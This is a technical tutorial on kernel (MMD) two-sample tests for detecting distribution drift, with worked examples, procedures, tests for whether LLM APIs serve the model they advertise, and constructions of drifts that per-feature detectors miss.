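With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x · y, the feature map φ(x) is x, so the mean embedding is the ordinary mean. The squared MMD is then the squared distance between the two means, and the test, like a t-test, misses drift that leaves the mean unchanged.

The polynomial kernel of degree m is k(x, y) = (1 + x · y)^m. For a single feature, the binomial theorem splits it into terms of the form C(m, j) · x^j · y^j, where C(m, j) is the binomial coefficient. Putting these into the formula for the MMD gives

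MMD² = Σ C(m, j) · (E x^j − E y^j)²

with j running from 1 to m. The sum is zero exactly when the first m moments agree. With several features, the moments include averages of products of different features, so a kernel of degree 2 also compares covariances.

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance between points where the Gaussian uses the squared distance. Roughly speaking, the Gaussian kernel is characteristic because its expansion contains every power of x, so its MMD compares every moment of the two distributions.

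How a kernel combines features matters as much as its shape. A Gaussian kernel on pairs of readings is the product of one Gaussian kernel per feature. Adding the per-feature kernels instead makes the squared MMD the sum of the squared MMDs of the marginals, so the test can't detect changes in the dependence between features.

With unlimited data, a test that uses a characteristic kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, but Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can guarantee its power at a fixed sample size. In their example, m² readings are drawn from a continuous distribution p, and q is the distribution that picks one of those readings at random. For large m, a window of m readings from q has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats (they give 63%, which is slightly too high), and in that case it looks exactly like a sample from p. Guaranteeing power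 therefore requires assumptions about how the distributions differ.

### A worked example

Suppose P takes the values −1 and +1 with probability 1/2 each, and Q takes the values −√2, 0 and √2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. With σ = 1, the Gaussian kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2), and the three averages are as follows.

| Pair | Possible distances and their probabilities | Average score |
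|---|---|---|
| Both from P | 0 (1/2), 2 (1/2) | 0.5677 |
| Both from Q | 0 (3/8), √2 (1/2), 2√2 (1/8) | 0.5612 |
| One from each | √2 − 1 (1/4), 1 (1/2), √2 + 1 (1/4) | 0.5463 |

For example, the average for two readings from P is ½ · 1 + ½ · exp(−2) = 0.5677. The squared MMD is 0.5677 + 0.5612 − 2 · 0.5463, or about 0.036.

The degree-2 polynomial kernel is (1 + xy)² = 1 + 2xy + x²y². Since both means are 0 and both variances are 1, its average is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for all three kinds of pair, and the squared MMD is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Degree 3 also gives 0, because both distributions are symmetric, so their third moments are zero. Degree 4 gives a squared MMD of 1, since the average fourth power is 1 under P and 2 under Q.

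The next table adds the temperature and pressure readings from the first section, scaled so that each feature takes the values −1 and +1. Values can't be compared across rows because each kernel has its own scale.

| Kernel | What the distributions share if the MMD is zero | Squared MMD, P and Q | Squared MMD, temperature and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Means | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | Means, variances, covariances | 0 | 2 |
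| Gaussians added across features | All marginals | 0.036 | 0 |
| Gaussian on all features jointly | Everything | 0.036 | 0.187 |

Gretton and colleagues use the witness function to find where two distributions differ. At any point t, it equals E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), where x is drawn from P and y from Q. In the example it is −0.077 at 0, where only Q has readings. At ±√2 it is +0.048, although P never takes those values, because P has twice as much probability nearby, at ±1. The witness function blurs differences finer than the bandwidth, so it can identify the region where the distributions differ but not the exact value.

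Whether 0.036 is large enough to detect depends on the number of readings in each window. With 100 readings, randomly reassigning them to the windows produces estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the test would usually raise an alarm. With 20 readings, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so the test would usually miss the drift.

### The procedure

1. **Scale the features.** The kernel depends on distances, so units matter. If the machine reports pressure in pascals, the readings are 100,000 and 300,000, and a difference of four degrees in temperature has no visible effect on the distance. Subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, using the same two numbers, computed from the pooled data, for both windows. Scaling each window separately would erase any drift in the means and variances.

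2. **Set the bandwidth.** The median heuristic sets σ to the median distance between two readings in the pooled data.

3. **Compute the statistic.** Score all pairs of pooled readings once, store the scores in a matrix, and compute the estimate of the squared MMD from it.

4. **Permute.** Shuffle the pooled readings, split them into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the statistic from the stored scores. Repeat this at least a few hundred times.

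5. **Read the p-value.** Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. If 7 of 200 shuffles reach the original value, the p-value is 8/201, or 0.040, and the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

The permutation test works because, without drift, it doesn't matter which window a reading came from, so the original split is no more likely than any other to give a large statistic. Adding 1 counts the original split as one of the possible splits and prevents a p-value of zero. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so a stricter alarm level requires more shuffles. The test also assumes that readings are independent. If a sensor reports every second, neighbouring readings resemble each other, so each window is more uniform than a shuffled one and false alarms become more frequent.

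### Why the median distance

Gretton and colleagues present the median as a compromise between very small and very large values of σ. If σ is close to zero, the scores between different readings are near 0, and so is the estimate, unless the data have many repeated values, like the example above. If σ is very large, all scores are near 1 and cancel out, so the estimate is again near 0.

A large bandwidth also changes what the test can find in practice. The Gaussian kernel is then approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²), and a kernel that is linear in the squared distance compares only means, as Yan and Zhang (2022) note in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*. The worked example uses σ = 1, which happens to be the median distance between two readings from the pooled data. With σ = 10, the squared MMD drops from 0.036 to about two billionths. The sampling noise shrinks much less, so the test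 has extremely low power and would need tens of millions of readings per window to detect the drift. It can still detect the drift with that much data because the kernel is still characteristic.

The median may not be the best bandwidth for a particular drift, and this problem gets worse with many features. But using the median does not invalidate the p-value, because shuffling doesn't change the pooled distances or their median.

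Formulas for the bandwidth vary, and some are wrong. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) uses the MMD to decide when to retrain a malware classifier. It defines the kernel as exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with σ the median distance. This divides a squared distance by a distance, so the kernel value depends on the units. If the median distance is 10, two readings that far apart get a kernel value of 0.00005, compared with 0.61 under the usual formula. The paper's MMD estimator also leaves out self-pairs but divides by n² instead of n(n − 1), which makes it too low on average. The experiments used an existing library, Alibi Detect, so these errors may not have affected the results, but the formulas are not safe to copy into code.

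### Large windows and random Fourier features

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of readings. Two windows of 1,000 readings have about two million pairs, which a laptop can handle easily. Two windows of 100,000 have about 20 billion, and the full matrix of scores takes up 320 gigabytes.

Gretton and colleagues propose a linear-time statistic for data streams. It repeatedly takes two new readings from each window, computes k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁) and discards the readings, then averages the results. This needs almost no memory, and because the average is approximately normal, the threshold can be set without shuffling. However, the statistic is noisier. In the worked example with 100 readings per window, its standard deviation without drift is about 0.10, ten times that of the full statistic. Matching the full statistic's noise level takes 10,000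 readings per window and about 20,000 kernel evaluations, roughly as many evaluations as the full statistic needs for 100 readings. The method therefore suits streams with plentiful data and limited memory.

Random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, keep all the readings but approximate the kernel. Yang (2026) uses them for drift detection in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, the design of a monitoring service for AI models. The method replaces φ(x) with a list of D cosines,

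z(x) = √(2/D) · cos(Wx + b)

where each row of the matrix W is a random direction, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ, and each entry of b is a random shift between 0 and 2π. The squared MMD is then approximately the squared distance between the average of z over one window and its average over the other.

This works because twice the product of two cosines equals the cosine of the difference of their angles plus the cosine of the sum. The random shift makes the cosine of the sum average to zero. That leaves the average of cos(w · (x − y)) over random w, which is exactly the Gaussian kernel.

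The method compares the two windows' average values on each cosine wave. For the distributions P and Q above, with b = 0, the averages are 0.878 and 0.880 on a slow wave (w = 0.5), but −0.42 and 0.02 on a faster one (w = 2). A larger bandwidth σ produces slower waves, which is why an oversized bandwidth hides this drift.

The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of readings. With 500 cosines, two windows of 100,000 readings require 100 million cosine evaluations instead of 20 billion kernel evaluations. Each permutation only has to average the stored cosines again, and Yang uses 200 permutations by default. The approximate kernel is no longer characteristic, because a fixed set of 500 averages cannot distinguish every pair of distributions. Since the cosines are random, a drift is unlikely to leave all 500 averages unchanged, though using too few cosines reduces the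 test's power. Yang cites a proof by Choi and Kim (2026) that, with a suitable number of cosines, the test can match the best achievable detection rates in less than quadratic time.

### Checking which language model an API serves

Kernels also exist for data that are not lists of numbers, such as text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use one to check whether a company that sells access to a language model runs the model it names. A provider can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights with fewer bits), and customers have no direct way to find out. The test compares a reference sample generated from the published weights with a current sample from the provider's API. If the reference is instead an earlier sample from the same API, the test becomes a drift detector.

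Both samples contain answers to the same prompts, and the kernel compares only answers to the same prompt. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). Gao and colleagues call this the Hamming kernel. Because it adds up one comparison per position, it compares only marginals, which here are the distributions of tokens at each position. The added Gaussians in the table above have the same limitation. Suppose one model answers "hot tea" or "iced coffee" with equal probability, and another answers "hot coffee" or "iced tea" with equal probability. The average score is 1 within each model and 1 between them, so the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

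Gao and colleagues prove this limitation in an appendix but chose the Hamming kernel anyway, because characteristic kernels for text did worse on small samples. One such kernel scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, but long answers almost never match exactly, so nearly every score is 0. Another, which counts all shared substrings, is slow to compute. With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and answers of up to 50 tokens, the Hamming kernel reached a median power of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own output. The exception was the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, where the Hamming kernel improved only slowly as the samples grew, while other tests eventually reached full power.

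The median hides large differences between models. These are the shares of tests that raised an alarm at the 5% level, for some of the models in the study:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
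| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For Gemma-2 9B with 8-bit weights, the test's power was no higher than its false alarm rate. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. Comparing characters instead of tokens lowers the test's power, but it still found every swap except some between Llama models, where power was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one of nine providers. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published weights. The test flagged 11 of the 31, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some deviations were as large as if the provider had substituted a different model. On programming tasks, however, the MMD correlated only moderately with the difference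 in accuracy (R² = 0.39), so a flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose audited endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

Later studies found weaknesses in the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) measured a power below 20%, and usually close to 5%, against quantized versions of smaller models. This is far below the median of 77.4%, though in line with the 8-bit results for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. The test also did no better than chance when the substitution affected only 20% of the traffic. This is because, when a share s of the answers comes from the substitute, the mean embedding moves only s times as far and the squared MMD is multiplied by s², which leaves 4% of the signal at 20%. The same study found large MMDs between instances of the same model at a reputable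 provider, so ordinary differences in how a provider runs a model can also trigger an alarm.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, applied the test to three "shadow APIs", which resell access to proprietary models without authorization. It rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. The outcome depended on the prompts. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers on a set of competition mathematics problems, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. In a check with known substitutions, the test had a false alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7% of substitutions. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing the test does not guarantee that an endpoint serves the right model.

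Continuous monitoring requires a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some APIs report for a single output token. The study queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, compared adjacent windows of 24 queries, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts where tiny changes to the model strongly alter the output. This method is as accurate as methods that use probabilities, and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

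In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use simpler data and no kernel. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, so that answers repeat and can be counted. They then compare the counts with a chi-squared test, which divides each squared difference by the count expected without drift. Gretton and colleagues had already said that the chi-squared statistic may be a better choice than the MMD for data with a few categories.

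With five such questions, each asked 50 times, the new test gave the correct verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models that Miao and colleagues examined in detail. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus a one-time charge of up to 96 cents for the reference answers. For some models, even minor configuration changes led to a rejection when no model had been substituted.

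## Building a drift that leaves means, variances and marginals unchanged

The temperature and pressure readings in the first section drift without changing any mean, variance or marginal. Far more harmful drifts of this kind are just as easy to build, and running a detector on them quickly shows what it compares. In one example, a cross that Hinder and colleagues described in 2019, two classes swap diagonals.

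### Two classes on a cross

Let u be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The two classes are equally common, with points of class +1 at (u, u), on the rising diagonal, and points of class −1 at (u, −u), on the falling one. If the classes swap diagonals, a classifier that used to label every point correctly will get them all wrong.

The drift a detector can find depends on the data it receives. The table uses the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations and lies between −1 and 1. The last column gives the squared MMD for a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1.

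| Data | What changes | First moment to change | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, both classes pooled | Nothing | None | 0 |
| X, one class at a time | The correlation, from +1 to −1 or the reverse | Average of X₁·X₂ | 0.228 |
| (X,Y), with true labels | How all three columns combine | Average of X₁·X₂·Y, from 1 to −1 | 0.098 |

Within a class, each feature is standard normal before and after the drift, because −u has the same distribution as u. The change is even harder to detect in the stacked vectors (X,Y). The two features together still form the cross, and each feature on its own is independent of the label, so each column and each pair of columns keeps its distribution. The covariance matrix of all three columns therefore stays the same, and the lowest-order moment that changes is of third order.

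Running HDDDM on each class separately does not detect this drift. It worked on Ditzler and Polikar's rotating checkerboard, and on their two classes moving around a circle, because the marginals within each class changed. Here those marginals stay the same, so the Hellinger distance for each feature in each class is zero.

The construction requires the distribution of u to be symmetric about zero. If u averaged 0.5, the centre of class +1 would move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5), and a t-test on that class's second feature would raise an alarm. The classes must also be the same size. If class +1 had 70% of the points and moved to the other diagonal, the pooled covariance would change from 0.4 to −0.4, and a detector could find the drift without labels.

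Hinder and colleagues argue that HDDDM and similar methods miss the swap, but they did not run any detector on the cross; their benchmark covers two other data sets. The argument is enough for per-feature tests, because a statistic that depends only on the marginals cannot detect a drift that leaves them unchanged. They also write that their own detector, which tests whether the data depend on time, detects the swap. That is true only if the data include the labels, because the pooled points do not depend on time.

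### Four points are enough

A smaller example similar to the cross has only four points. Both features take the values −1 and +1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The label is Y = X₁·X₂ before the drift and Y = −X₁·X₂ after it.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y before | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

No row of three values occurs both before and after the drift, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. A single labelled reading is enough to tell whether it came from before or after the drift, because the product of its three values is +1 before and −1 after.

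Yet in both periods, each column is +1 half the time and each pair of columns takes its four combinations equally often, so even a full histogram of every pair would show no difference. Every value squares to 1, so any product of powers of the columns simplifies to a product of distinct columns. Of these products, only X₁·X₂·Y has an average that changes.

A polynomial kernel of degree 2 on all three columns therefore gives a squared MMD of exactly 0. A polynomial kernel of degree 3 includes the triple product and gives 24, and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 gives 0.32.

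This pattern is called parity, and the third column need not be a label. For example, it could record whether a lamp with two switches is on. At first the lamp is on when both switches are in the same position, and after a rewiring it is on when they differ. All three columns are sensor readings, so the drift is in P(X) and a detector can find it without labels, provided it compares all three columns together. The same construction works with any number of columns, although the signal in a Gaussian kernel shrinks as their number grows.

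### A correlation that changes sign

A more realistic example than switches has two standard normal features whose correlation changes from +0.8 to −0.8. Both features are on the same side of their average in 80% of readings before the drift, and in only 20% afterwards. On a scatter plot, the points form a long ellipse that turns by 90 degrees.

Each feature remains standard normal, so each per-feature Hellinger distance is 0. The joint distance is large. For two normal distributions with the same mean and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the squared Hellinger distance, on the scale where the maximum is 1, is

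H² = 1 − (det Σ₁ · det Σ₂)^(1/4) / det((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)^(1/2)

Both determinants are 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The average of the two matrices has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 1. Therefore H² = 1 − √0.36 = 0.4. If HDDDM computed the distance on the features jointly, it would get 0.89 on its scale, where the maximum is 1.41.

The MMD also has a closed form here. With bandwidth 1, the average kernel score of two readings is 1/√det(I + Σ + Σ′), where I is the identity matrix and Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices of their distributions. This average is 1/√6.44 = 0.394 for two readings from the same window and 1/√9 = 0.333 for two from different windows. The squared MMD is therefore 2 · (0.394 − 0.333), or about 0.12.

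Weaker correlations give much smaller distances:

| Correlation before and after | Each per-feature Hellinger distance | Joint squared Hellinger distance | Squared MMD, bandwidth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 and −0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.040 |
| +0.8 and −0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.121 |
| +0.95 and −0.95 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.195 |

Such a flip can matter a great deal even without a fitted model. For example, a safety rule might stop a machine when temperature and pressure, each measured in standard deviations above its mean, add up to more than 3. With a correlation of −0.8, the two usually cancel and the rule triggers about once in a million readings. With a correlation of +0.8, it triggers on 5.7% of readings, though the separate charts for temperature and pressure look the same as before.

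Unlike the cross, this drift has been tested experimentally. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues generated streams of 750 readings in which the covariance of two normal features changed sign, usually alongside three features of pure noise. A second data set had two overlapping squares that turned by 90 degrees. Over 500 runs per setting, the per-feature KS test performed close to chance on both data sets. It did much better on a third, where a shift along the diagonal changed each marginal. The kernel methods' results varied far less across the three data sets.

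### What the marginals leave open

With the ten features and 20 bins per feature from the section on HDDDM, a joint histogram has about ten trillion cells. The marginals fix 19 numbers per feature, or 190 in all, and the covariances between features fix 45 more. The rest of the joint distribution can drift without changing the marginals or covariances. Joint histograms for all 45 pairs of features would fix another 16,245 numbers in place of the covariances, but would still miss a change in parity.

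Statisticians have a name for the part that the marginals leave open, the copula. It is the function C in

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where F is the joint cumulative distribution, the probability that every feature is at or below the given values, and F_j is the same for feature j alone. Each F_j turns a reading into its rank, as a share between 0 and 1, and C describes how the ranks of different features go together. A drift that keeps every marginal is a change in C and in nothing else.

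*Detecting changes in cross-sectional dependence in multivariate time series* (2012) develops a test for such changes. Earlier tests often tracked Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the probability that two random readings are in the same order on both features minus the probability that they are in opposite orders. These tests have good power when tau changes, but the paper calls them "obviously useless" when the copula changes and tau does not.

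The pooled cross is also an example of that when compared with a round cloud of points in which the two features are independent and standard normal. The two distributions have the same marginals, and both have zero covariance and zero Kendall's tau. But on the cross, an extreme value of one feature always comes with an equally extreme value of the other, while in the cloud it usually does not. The lowest-order moment that differs is the average of X₁²·X₂², a fourth-order moment, which is 3 on the cross and 1 in the cloud. The squared MMD at bandwidth 1 is only 0.017, about a seventh of its value for the correlation flip.

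### Making such a drift from existing data

A simple way to produce a moment-matched drift is to shuffle each column of the current window separately. Each column keeps the same values, so its marginal, mean and variance don't change, but the values in a row no longer come from the same observation.

1. Take a window from a quiet period, one that the detector does not flag when it compares it with the reference.
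2. Make a copy and put each column into its own random order. In the Python library NumPy, `rng.permuted(X, axis=0)` does this. The similar `rng.permutation(X)` moves whole rows, which leaves the dependence intact and produces no drift.
3. Compare the original and the copy with the reference, using the same settings.

A per-feature t-test, KS test or HDDDM distance must give the same result for the original and the copy, apart from rounding. If it does not, the shuffling contains a mistake. A detector meant to use the features jointly should give different results. If it gives the same result for both, it is comparing only marginals, as the kernel that adds one Gaussian per feature does.

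Shuffling pulls correlations towards zero, which is a milder drift than a flip. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.8, the joint squared Hellinger distance is 0.15, compared with 0.40 for the flip, and the squared MMD is 0.036, compared with 0.121. Several variants are useful:

- For a weaker drift, shuffle only some of the rows among themselves. With 30% of the rows, correlations fall by about 30%.
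- For a stronger drift, reverse one column by rank, so that its smallest value changes places with its largest, its second smallest with its second largest, and so on. The marginal stays the same, and Kendall's tau with every other column changes sign if there are no ties.
- To see whether a class-by-class detector compares more than marginals, shuffle the columns within each class.
- For a drift purely in P(Y|X), shuffle the label column and leave the features alone. No method that receives only X can respond to this one.

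Some columns have to be shuffled together. Otherwise, a colour stored as three yes/no columns would produce items that are both red and blue, and a shuffled year of birth would contradict the age. A joint detector may find such impossible rows easily, and its success would then be little evidence that it can detect realistic drift. Shuffling also destroys the time order within the window, which affects detectors that use it. If the features were already independent, shuffling does not change their joint distribution, so there is no drift to find.

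The column shuffle is easy to confuse with another permutation that benchmarks use to create drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) injects drift into seven real data sets, and one of its methods reorders the features in every row in the same way, so pressure readings might end up in the temperature column. This usually changes the marginals drastically, so a per-feature test can detect this drift even if it can't detect changes in dependence.

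The same framework includes a label swap, which gives one class the label of another without changing the feature vectors. As expected, the two unsupervised detectors in the comparison did poorly on changes in the labels. But the swap also changes how common each label is, so a detector with access to the true labels could find it by counting them, which would not work on the cross.

### Which detector misses which drift

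The following table covers five drifts. The temperature that starts to swing between 18 and 26 instead of 20 and 24 comes from the section on per-feature tests. The change of shape is the pair P and Q from the section on kernels, two distributions of a single feature with equal means and variances. The other three are the correlation flip, the cross that turns into a round cloud, and four-point parity with all three columns available to the detector. "Yes" means the statistic is above zero with unlimited data.

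| Detector and what it compares | Wider swings | Change of shape | Correlation flip | Cross to cloud | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test: means | No | No | No | No | No |
| Variance test: variances | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| KS test: marginals | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| HDDDM: histograms of marginals | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Covariance monitor: variances and covariances | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
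| Degree-2 kernel: means, variances and covariances | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gaussian kernel on all columns: everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The KS test and the degree-2 kernel each detect a drift that the other misses, so replacing per-feature tests with a monitor for means and covariances catches some drifts they missed but misses others they caught. A variance test or a covariance monitor misses a pure shift in the mean, the one change a t-test is designed to detect. HDDDM misses slightly more drifts than the KS test, because values can move within a bin without changing the histogram.

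*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) calls a drift that exploits such a blind spot a "metric adversarial". Its examples of vulnerable detectors include per-feature KS tests and detectors that compare a neural network's outputs instead of the raw data. No such drift exists if the detector's distance is zero only for identical distributions, as with a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian.

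The Gaussian kernel may detect less in practice than its row of "Yes" entries suggests. *Detecting changes in cross-sectional dependence in multivariate time series* points out that tests for any change in the joint distribution seem to have little power at moderate sample sizes when only the copula changes. Rohmer (2015) makes the same point in *Some results on change-point detection in cross-sectional dependence of multivariate data*, and adds that an alarm from a copula test shows a change in dependence only if the marginals have stayed constant. Rohmer's own test allows for changes in the marginals, but only at known times.

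### Where such drift comes from

The most common source of such drift may be the data pipeline. Many pipelines standardise each batch with its own mean and standard deviation, which removes any drift in either. The t-statistic between two standardised batches is always exactly zero, so the test never raises an alarm, whether or not the data have drifted.

If a pipeline replaces each value with its rank in the batch, every column contains the values 1 to N when there are no ties. The KS statistic between two such batches of equal size is always zero, so the charts look stable even if the raw data has drifted. After ranking, only the dependence between features can still drift, and per-feature tests cannot detect that. Running per-feature tests on the raw data, before ranking, lets them detect changes in the marginals.

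Software faults can shuffle a column. A faulty database join may attach each customer's income to someone else's record, or a script may sort one column of a table without reordering the others. The column keeps all its values, so its marginal is unchanged, but the values are now in the wrong rows. Some privacy methods deliberately swap values between records, which similarly disrupts the dependence between columns.

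A control system can hide a change in a machine by keeping each variable within its usual range. Suppose a controller normally opens a valve as the temperature rises, but a wiring fault makes it close the valve instead. If another part of the system compensates, the temperature and the valve position may each vary about as much as before while their correlation changes sign.

An opponent can also create such drift deliberately. A fraudster who knows the typical range of each field in an application can stay within every range and still submit combinations that no honest customer would. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead a classifier, are similar. In the image benchmark that Pullu and colleagues reran, windows of 1,000 altered colour photographs were the hardest case. The KS tests, on raw pixels and on random projections, detected none of the changes, and a kernel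 test detected only 7% even though it had access to the joint distribution. Pullu and colleagues explain that such alterations target the classifier's decision boundary and barely affect the distribution of any single pixel.

A drift that leaves every marginal exactly unchanged is probably rare outside a pipeline that normalises each batch. Most changes that alter how features depend on each other also slightly shift the distribution of at least one feature, and a per-feature test with enough data will detect that shift. The test may need a lot of data, however, because the part of the drift it can detect may be far smaller than the part that does harm.

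### The case for testing marginals anyway

Per-feature tests need little memory. For ten features with 20 bins each, HDDDM stores 200 counts for the reference data, while a full joint histogram would need 41 terabytes at four bytes per count.

Per-feature tests also show which feature changed. A kernel test on 50 columns returns a single p-value, so someone still has to find out what changed. Many everyday faults affect one column at a time, such as a stuck sensor, a supplier's switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or an update that fills missing ages with zeros.

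For changes of this sort, per-feature tests can also need less data than joint ones. When every image in the rerun by Pullu and colleagues had noise, the kernel test needed 1,000 images to detect the drift, and the per-pixel KS test needed 50. With noise in half the images, the KS test needed 200, and the kernel test had not detected the drift at 1,000, the largest size they tried for it. But when they instead removed one class of images entirely, the kernel test needed 500 images and the KS test needed 10,000.

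In their survey, Hinder and colleagues advise relying on per-feature analysis only if drift in the correlations is unimportant or very unlikely, and otherwise suggest combining several detectors. Combining them need not raise more false alarms than using a single test. If the per-feature tests share a level of 2.5% and a joint test gets the other 2.5%, the overall false alarm rate is at most 5% per comparison by the Bonferroni bound. When only the joint test raises an alarm, a change in dependence is the first explanation to check, though a small change spread over many marginals can produce the same result.

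## When a kernel test also misses the drift: dimension, sample size and kernel choice

A test with a Gaussian kernel can detect any change in distribution given enough data, but it can still have almost no power if the squared MMD is far smaller than the sampling noise. This gap can grow very large as the number of features increases. Extending the four-point parity example to more features allows an exact calculation.

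### Parity across many features

Suppose each of d features is either −1 or +1. In the reference window, the product of all d features is always +1, and every combination with that product is equally likely. The current window is the same except that the product is always −1. Any d − 1 of the features behave like independent fair coin flips in both windows, so only the product of all d changes.

1. If two readings differ in h features, their squared distance is 4h. The Gaussian kernel is then a^h, with a = exp(−2/σ²).
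2. The probability of a combination changes by 2/2^d, with the sign of its product.
3. The squared MMD is therefore 4 times the average of (product of x) · (product of y) · a^h, where x and y are independent and all combinations are equally likely.
4. This average splits into one factor per feature. Half the time the two values agree and the factor is 1, and half the time they differ and it is −a, so each feature contributes (1 − a)/2.

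The result is

MMD² = 4 · ((1 − a)/2)^d

With σ = 1 and d = 3, this gives the 0.32 from the previous section. The median heuristic gives a larger bandwidth. Two readings differ in half their features on average, so their average squared distance is 2d and σ² is about 2d.

For comparison, the next table includes a more ordinary fault, in which all combinations are equally likely at first and then one feature sticks at +1. With n readings per window, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation between 0.3/n and 0.5/n in all these cases. The "readings" columns give the window size at which the squared MMD equals one standard deviation of noise. Reliable detection takes about 2.5 times as many readings.

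| Features | Parity: squared MMD | Parity: readings | Stuck feature: squared MMD | Stuck feature: readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 45 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 16,000 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 trillion | 0.03 | 9 |

The parity drift is still as large as a drift can be, and someone who knew to multiply the ten features together could detect it with four readings per window.

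### Why large distances hide the details

Parity is an extreme case, but kernel tests have a similar difficulty with ordinary data. For p independent normal features with variance 1, the squared distance between two readings has a mean of 2p and a standard deviation of √(8p). That is 200 ± 28 for 100 features and 20,000 ± 283 for 10,000 features. As p grows, all readings become almost equally far apart in relative terms.

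The median heuristic scales the bandwidth to the typical distance, so the kernel only ever receives distances from a narrow range. Over a narrow range, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line. Yan and Zhang make this precise with a Taylor expansion. Write s for the squared distance divided by p, τ for its average, and f for the kernel as a function of s:

f(s) = f(τ) + f′(τ) · (s − τ) + ½ · f″(τ) · (s − τ)² + …

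Since s − τ is of order 1/√p, each further term is smaller than the last.

- The first two terms involve only average squared distances. Between windows, the average is the sum of all variances in both windows plus the squared distance between the means. These terms can therefore reveal a change in the means or in the total variance (the trace of the covariance matrix), but nothing else.
- The squared term adds the covariances. If the means and total variance match, it contributes 2f″(τ)/p² times the sum of squared changes in the entries of the covariance matrix. That is at most of order 1/p.
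- Differences in third and fourth moments contribute at most an amount of order 1/p², and fifth and sixth moments at most 1/p⁴.

The noise comes mainly from the linear term and is of order 1/(N√p), where N is the total number of readings. Dividing each contribution by the noise shows how fast N must grow with p for the test to detect that kind of change.

| Features p | Covariances: √p | Third and fourth moments: p^1.5 | Fifth and sixth moments: p^3.5 |
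|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 | 32 billion |

These are only rates of growth. The theory leaves out constant factors, so they can't be used to plan sample sizes. The covariance column also understates the sample size needed when only a few covariances change, because it assumes changes across all the features. Suppose two normally distributed features switch from a correlation of +0.8 to −0.8. If only those two features are tested, using the median bandwidth, the test needs about 9 readings per window for the signal to equal one standard deviation of noise. With 98 unrelated features added, it needs about 2,200.

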